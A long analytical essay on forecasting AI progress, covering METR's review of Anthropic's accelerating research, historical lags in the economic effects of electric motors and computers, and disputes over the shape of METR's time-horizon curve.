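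Employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR gives these answers little weight. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

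Still, the two numbers conflict less than they seem to. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 percent of their work and did nothing for the rest, they would finish everything in about half the time. An estimate based on the amount of code is similar. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All of his economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, which may not hold if AI writes longer programs, and some of his colleagues disagree.

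Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right about that risk, but the redactions leave the public with better evidence for the faster rate than for its cause.

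In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

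### Disputes over the cause

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have shown to work, and its progress should slow once it reaches the front. METR similarly acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The best score from any company on Epoch AI's public index is not rising twice as fast as before, though the index leaves out unreleased models.

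Naam also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the speed-up probably came from faster growth in inputs such as money but don't settle how much AI contributed. This conflicts less with METR's view than it seems to. METR ruled out training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. An economist could also count money spent on running AI agents as an input, while METR could count it as a contribution from AI.

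If revenue from better AI paid for the extra research inputs, spending was part of the feedback loop. But if investors simply decided to put in more money, progress should slow when they stop. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, reads the report much more pessimistically. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away, though he says bottlenecks or faulty estimates could change this. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as new data arrived and is not confident in this finding. AP quotes its conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. People are therefore still needed, although Anthropic's researchers described signs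 that this could soon change.

### What one faster year can tell a forecaster

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, which is good evidence that Anthropic's rate on this index rose. The evidence is weaker if anybody chose October 2025 as the dividing date after looking at the curve, because people who look for a sharp bend will usually find one. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and progress on those may have sped up more than progress on research judgment.

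A new method can also raise the rate of progress once without causing further increases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

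The next table shows three futures consistent with a year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate. It measures further progress by how many years it would have taken at the old rate.

| What happens next | After 1 more year | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate returns to its old level | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The rate stays at 1.9 times the old one | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| The rate rises by another factor of 1.9 each year | 3.6 | 10.5 | 23.5 |

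Another year of measurements should distinguish the last row from the others, provided Anthropic keeps publishing its scores and the benchmarks stay hard enough. It would help less in finding the cause. For that, researchers would need to know whether the rate kept rising while spending and staff grew no faster than before, and whether it also rose at companies that were never behind.

The population record is a reason for caution about extending trends. Between 1960 and 1975 the world's population grew by about 2 percent a year, faster than the 1.7 percent that von Foerster's formula predicted. Those fifteen years of data seemed to confirm that growth was feeding on itself, but birth rates were already falling.

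## Electric motors and office computers: long delays before economic effects

A technology can work well for decades before it noticeably raises economic output. American manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Office computers also took a long time to raise productivity. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on output could lag decades behind its capabilities.

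The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which addressed why productivity was barely growing while American businesses were buying huge numbers of computers. He pointed out that around 1900, nearly two decades after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

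### One motor for 1,200 looms

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a factory worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke, the whole factory could stop.

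Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. For the next decade they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms.

This was a sensible choice at the time. The owners had to replace only the power source of a system they understood, and electricity let them use water power from a dam upriver. But the shafts wasted as much energy in friction as before, and the machines stood in the same rows. For a plant that needed a lot of power, a large steam engine was usually still cheaper.

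Manufacturers next divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The larger gains came when they gave every machine a separate motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They no longer needed strong walls to support heavy shafts, so they could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange the machines in the order the work required and alter one department while the others kept running.

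Factory owners had good reason to wait, because their steam-driven plants still worked and replacing them early would have lost money. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when the inflation-adjusted price of electricity from utilities fell substantially. Electric motors provided just over 50 percent of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

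### The surge of the 1920s

The next table compares two decades of American manufacturing, calculated from indexes that Devine reproduces.

| Change over the decade | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +25% | −5% |
| Capital | +71% | +8% |
| Output per hour | +12% | +72% |
| Output per unit of capital | −18% | +52% |

In the earlier decade, manufacturers produced more mainly by adding workers and especially equipment. In the 1920s they produced far more with slightly fewer hours of work and hardly any extra capital. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital together. David and Wright report that in manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

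Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, and industries that electrified more also tended to get more out of their capital. But other changes contributed too. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading, and companies were investing heavily in new plants, which they could design around motors from the start.

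Britain offers a partial check on how much electricity contributed to productivity growth. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British manufacturers could copy methods that Americans had taken decades to work out. Yet their total factor productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. Britain gained much less from electricity than the United States did, despite adopting it faster. David and Wright point to differences in schooling and management, though British exporters also struggled in the 1920s for reasons unrelated to electricity.

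Even in America, productivity in most of the economy grew far more slowly than in manufacturing. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) attributes 83 percent of the growth in total factor productivity outside farming in the 1920s to manufacturing. During the Depression, manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast as in the 1920s.

### Computers and a timetable that nobody had

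In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American total factor productivity grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989.

Some economists thought the statistics were missing real gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David believed the gains would come, but only after firms had spent decades changing how they worked. The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler explanation, which was that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to have much effect on growth yet. He estimated that hardware and software together were adding only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth.

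Productivity growth then revived, with output per hour in American business rising about 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, a full percentage point faster than in the first half of the decade. This supported David's view, which he had published five years before the revival began. But productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, so computers did not raise it permanently.

David and Wright were themselves wary of using electricity to predict when computers would affect the economy. They noticed that computers had spread through American business almost exactly as fast as smaller electric motors had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914, but warned that this was probably a coincidence. The history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to follow, since a surge depended on decisions that companies and governments had not yet made.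 David adds that firms can spend years on ways of working that they eventually abandon.

### Investment that the statistics miss

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure the economy. When a company trains its staff or redesigns its procedures, it creates something valuable that national statistics mostly leave out of output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes the resulting error in measured productivity, which looks like a letter J on a graph. Measured productivity at first falls below true productivity, because workers are spending time on investments that the statistics omit. Later it grows faster than true productivity, because those investments start to produce goods that the statistics include.

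A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, the firm moves 10 of them to redesigning its procedures around a new technology. Their work is as valuable as the goods they would have made, so after two years the firm owns a hidden asset worth 20 units. From year 3, everyone makes goods again, and the new procedures add 4 units a year.

| Year | Goods produced | Hidden investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
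|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

True productivity never changes, because the hidden investment is counted as output while the firm is making it, and the asset is later counted as an input that accounts for the 4 extra units. The official figure drops by 10 percent, stays there for a year and then jumps by 16 percent. By year 4, measured growth is accurate again. A technology that also made workers more efficient would add a real gain, but the statistics would still show it at the wrong time.

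Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values to estimate the size of the hidden investment. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and machines would cost to replace, part of the difference may be the value of its procedures and skills. After adjusting for such assets, the economists estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

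The growth in that gap adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth between the two dates. This helps to explain why growth was slow in the period, but growth was still far from a boom with the addition included. The method also depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they are too optimistic about AI, the method counts the excess in share prices as capital, so it is hard to rely on when AI shares are expensive.

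The J-curve also makes weak early results hard to interpret. A company halfway through a successful reorganisation can report the same results as one that is wasting its money. Anyone who explains weak results with the J-curve should therefore be able to say when the gains should appear and in which firms.

### AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its large effects to take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

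*AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in methods from progress in applications, and both from adoption. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in slides of the same title. Large language models are a method, and a code editor built on one is an application. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The deeper change, which he calls adaptation, might be that everyone uses software custom-made for them.

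Each stage has its own limits. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not safely let the cars learn from mistakes on real roads. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it from documents. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

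For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. The tasks that would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, are also the hardest to grade.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods could improve suddenly, and say their argument would survive an arbitrary speed-up. In their later guide to the essay, as summarised in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also argue that people can get an AI tool instantly but still need time to fit it into their work. They say they struggle to find middle ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027* because the two groups make fundamentally different assumptions about how technology changes society.

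Adoption does seem to be a separate step from invention, but the claim that it takes decades has weaker support. That claim rests on a few past technologies, and Britain electrified its factories much faster than the United States once others had worked out how to do it.

### Adoption and results in 2026

AI products are gaining users and revenue extremely fast. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Sherwood News reported early in 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it had roughly doubled again.

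AI use is growing more slowly among firms. US Census Bureau figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026, show the share of American firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, or 6 percentage points a year. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by a little over 2 points a year between 1899 and 1919. AI's rate is more than twice that, but the comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because the share of factory power measures how much work motors did, while a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI very little.

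Many people can have a technology and still use it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has surely grown since then, but the survey shows that the number of users can be a poor guide to output.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This pattern could reflect a J-curve, in which gains arrive well after the investment, or managers may have overestimated the technology.

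Programming is a better test, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding activity rose by the full 180 percent, each release now takes more than twice as much of it as before. Some of the extra code may be awaiting human review, and some may not be worth releasing.

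A 30 percent rise is still large. American manufacturers took about five years to raise their output per hour by that much in the 1920s, their best decade on record. Given the download figures, it is less clear whether the extra releases benefit users.

AI revenue may still be too small to show up in national statistics, as Sichel argued about computers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue was a little over $100 billion in August, equal to about a third of one percent of American output, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, their gains would equal only about 1 percent of output. Carollo and colleagues' finding of a small effect on national productivity is therefore roughly what one would expect at this stage, whether or not the effect grows later.

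### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

People who expect faster effects reply that AI doesn't need new wires or buildings, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. Makrehchi also argues that each wave of computing has spread faster than the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this confuses availability with use. Generative AI reached 40 percent of Americans in two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this common comparison ignores how expensive a computer was.

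The history of factories supports this view. The first electric motors were easy to install because owners left the rest of the factory unchanged, which is also why the owners gained little from them. Similarly, an employee who asks a chatbot to polish the same weekly report for the same manager is using a new tool without changing the rest of the work.

The other half of the reply, that AI can help with its own adoption, is stronger. Electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to use it. This could remove much of the work that delayed the economic effects of earlier technologies. People will still have to settle who is legally responsible for mistakes and persuade managers to give up departments. Programming is where AI can help most with its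 own adoption, but it is also where increases in activity have most exceeded increases in finished products.

New companies may matter more than either argument. Much of the gain from electricity came when manufacturers built new plants, which happened slowly because factories last for decades. A software or consulting firm can start without old procedures and compete within months. AI's economic effects will therefore probably arrive sooner than electricity's did, at least in businesses that need little equipment and few licences. The adoption data so far are not enough to estimate a date.

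### What a capability curve can date

Someone in 1900 who knew exactly how good electric motors would become could have worked out that factories would eventually be able to run each machine separately. Predicting when the productivity surge of the 1920s would come would also have required forecasting the price of power, the age of existing factories and American immigration law. When an effect depends on many people reorganising their work, a capability trend can at best show the earliest date it could happen.

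Some effects need no such reorganisation. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for regulatory approval. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, although Naam's data suggest that even in that research, systems handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest in these cases, because they expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment across society.

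Human oversight of AI mostly develops slowly, like the economic effects of electric motors and office computers. A hospital that wants to check an AI system's diagnoses needs trained reviewers, records they can use, and rules about who can overrule whom. It can put these in place only as fast as hospitals normally change.

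## METR's time-horizon curve and the dispute over its shape

Forecasters often start from METR's time-horizon chart when they estimate the earliest date at which AI could do some kind of work. The chart's points lie close to a rising straight line on a logarithmic axis. Critics have argued that the line is the early part of an S-curve, or that it greatly exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary work.

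### From timed tasks to a trend

METR uses tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing a function or training a simple classifier. According to Nguyen and Fithian, software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR combines the successful times using a geometric mean, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours rather than two and a half. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks that have no valid time, for instance because too few people succeeded.

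AI systems then attempt each task, usually several times, with the same instructions and scoring. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. For a given β, a higher α means a more capable system, and β measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50 percent time horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = α/β.

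The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. These two figures are enough to work out the whole curve relating success to task length. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as task length doubles 3.4 times, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third.

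| Time a human needs | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 24 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

Success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a five-hour horizon still fails a fifth of the tasks that take a person half an hour.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In METR's original analysis, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the log horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method did not force the points into a line.

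METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it, which is why METR chose human time as its measure. The paper suggests that AI agents fail more often because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the skill for a single step.

### Which doubling time?

The doubling time depends heavily on which models are included in the trend line. The original paper estimated about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it included only a handful of models from that period. In January, METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and gave the three other doubling times in the next table. The last column starts from 12 hours, METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

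| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon one year after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original paper) | about 7 months | 3.3× | 39 hours |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 206 hours |

After one year, the forecast time horizon is about one working week at the slowest growth rate and five at the fastest. After two years, it is about three working weeks at the slowest and more than a year and a half of full-time work at the fastest. Two people can therefore accept every point on the chart, agree that growth is exponential, and still make very different forecasts.

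A trend fitted to a short window uses few models, so one unusual release can change its slope. A longer window includes models from before developers trained AI to reason at length, a change that may have permanently altered the rate of progress. Longer records gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, but the older models would mislead a forecaster if AI progress had a structural break in 2024.

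### An S-curve fitted to the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth in the horizon should already have been slowing. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

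An important difference is how each team measured error. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes. The next table compares the two measures for two models, using rounded horizons and invented fitted values.

| Model | Measured horizon | Value on the curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logs |
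|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 180 minutes | 190 minutes | 100 | 0.003 |

When a curve is fitted in minutes, a 6 percent error on GPT-5 counts six times as much as an error by a factor of two on GPT-4. When it is fitted in logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts more than 160 times as much as the GPT-5 error. A fit in minutes therefore gives almost no weight to the models from 2019 to 2023 and follows the latest few. Most smooth curves look nearly straight over a short period, and an S-curve is straightest around its inflection point, so an S-curve fitted in minutes tends to have its inflection point among the latest models.

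The uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the horizon and often amounts to a factor of two or more, which is the usual reason for working in logarithms. Minutes would be a reasonable choice if METR measured every horizon to within the same number of minutes.

The S-curve fit very closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These errors correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR fitted its curve to minimise a different error. Their S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential.

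Even so, the S-curve's ceiling is as unstable as METR warned. Suppose three models come out at equal intervals, and the first two have horizons of 40 and 80 minutes. An S-curve can pass exactly through all three points, and its ceiling depends on the third model's horizon.

| Horizon of the third model | Ceiling of the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 140 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| 150 minutes | 10.7 hours |
| 155 minutes | 21.3 hours |
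| 160 minutes | none |

A 14 percent change in one measurement can make the difference between a time-horizon ceiling of about five hours and no ceiling, and METR's measurements are much less precise than that. Measuring more models would help, but only once the horizons had clearly begun to level off.

Later models give a better test of the S-curve. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, two months before GPT-5 came out with a horizon of about three hours. The reported error means the curve passes within about 20 minutes of every model, so its ceiling must be below about seven hours. METR estimates 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so this model alone doesn't rule the curve out. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is much stronger evidence against it, even allowing for METR's caution, reported in *AI can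 do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, that measurements at that level are noisy. METR changed some of its tasks before testing these two models, but this hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about five hours on both versions.

The failure of this curve does not refute everything Ge and colleagues argued. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not settle the question. They were less careful in their abstract, where they wrote that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term.

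They also proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon depends on its base abilities multiplied by a factor for reasoning, with a separate S-curve for each:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In this version, base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, but reasoning reached its own in June 2026. The strong results of early 2026 therefore conflict with this version much less.

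Ge and colleagues also proved a simplified result about such products. If three technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, overall growth starts at the sum of their three rates, slows as each technology levels off, and stops after the last one does. Growth can continue only if developers keep adding new technologies, as in the chain of S-curves behind computer chips. On this view, it is fair to say that anyone who extends METR's line is predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming.

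### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison found acceleration on three of four measures. It avoids one weakness of the S-curve study by testing predictions against later results. Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves to early results, checked how well each predicted what followed, then added a data point and repeated the process. They compared the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

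A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described those three measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so the two straight lines for that measure mean that the horizon itself grew exponentially in each group. Ge and colleagues proposed a similar division into base abilities and reasoning, but Epoch AI's lines have no ceiling.

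The comparison is limited evidence against a plateau because none of the eight curves levels off. Epoch AI constrained five of them so that they could not slow down, and the simplest was a single straight line. Only the pair of lines and the line with a possible bend could have shown a lower recent growth rate, and they showed a higher one for the three measures. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not pin down the growth rate.

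The comparison is also not fully independent of METR, whose time horizon was one of the four measures. The fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of rate. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

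### Is every tenfold gain the same?

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the first step is much easier for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, whereas Nguyen and Fithian allowed any rising curve. Their curve was nearly straight over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

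A small gain in ability can therefore carry a model across that range and greatly lengthen its horizon. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 could do tasks of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that tenfold gain crossed the flat stretch, so it probably required less improvement than the chart suggests. This reasoning doesn't apply to the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, because longer tasks in that range are harder for AI.

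Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's, which is good evidence that the flat stretch is real for this set of tasks. They don't challenge the exponential growth in the horizons, and they found that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall. But their result makes it risky to convert a horizon into a general level of ability. If METR adds tasks that take people weeks, the relation between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again, so researchers would have to check it with the new tasks.

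### How far can the human times be trusted?

Errors in the human times can greatly change the horizons without changing the trend. If every time is wrong by the same factor, c, the whole line moves up or down, but its slope stays the same:

log(c · horizon) = log(c) + log(horizon)

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested more complicated errors by including failed human attempts and the uncertainty from having few testers. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

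The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. Those engineers would have finished sooner than typical ones, so the longest tasks would seem shorter than they are. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. ErnestScribbler's analysis also needs an independent check because AI wrote practically all of its code.

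Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is much more critical. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because they involve no coordination with other agents, rarely require conserving a limited resource, and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. METR had itself described these differences from real work. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

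ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the doubling time would change little even if the objection about testers were right. The objection about tasks is more serious, because correcting the human times cannot show how AI performs on work that METR left out.

### When the tasks run out

To measure a system's horizon, METR needs both tasks the system usually fails and tasks it usually completes. The January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted them within weeks. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time.

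Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval for that model's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that many of the human times for the longest tasks are guesses. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is about 11 months of progress at the rate since 2024, or more than two years at the original rate. A forecaster therefore can't tell from this one measurement which rate is right.

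Lee warned in April 2026 that the apparent speed-up over the previous few months might be a statistical artefact. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored twice as high as the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

When a model succeeds at nearly all of a test's tasks, the test gives a much better lower limit on the model's time horizon than upper limit. Claude Mythos Preview's result is therefore useful evidence against an S-curve with a ceiling of seven hours, but little evidence for or against one with a ceiling of 100 hours. In June METR also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust.

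A shortage of hard tasks can also create a false plateau. If the hardest tasks in a set take 20 hours, scores will bunch near the top even while the models keep improving. Anyone who sees METR's curve flatten would have to check that METR still had enough tasks the models could not do.

### Longer tasks and judgment

According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. The new doubling time for capabilities that are still improving exponentially is reportedly about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold gain in a year. This is between METR's January estimates of doubling time for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

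Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR describes the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations of AI, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff reportedly found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless an evaluation could meet the bar without being useful.

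The models improved at this task over the year, but their grades are too broad to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Developers face a similar problem in training. They can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but they may need months to find out whether it chose a good research direction.

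Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weaker results. The results support his general view that progress on checkable tasks can outpace progress on other tasks, but they don't show how long that gap will last.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure success on the work that their own staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimates for its research tasks:

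| Time a human would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, so task length is evidently only part of what makes real work difficult for AI. Agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

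Naam uses the companies' data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. The METR-style horizons he infers from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

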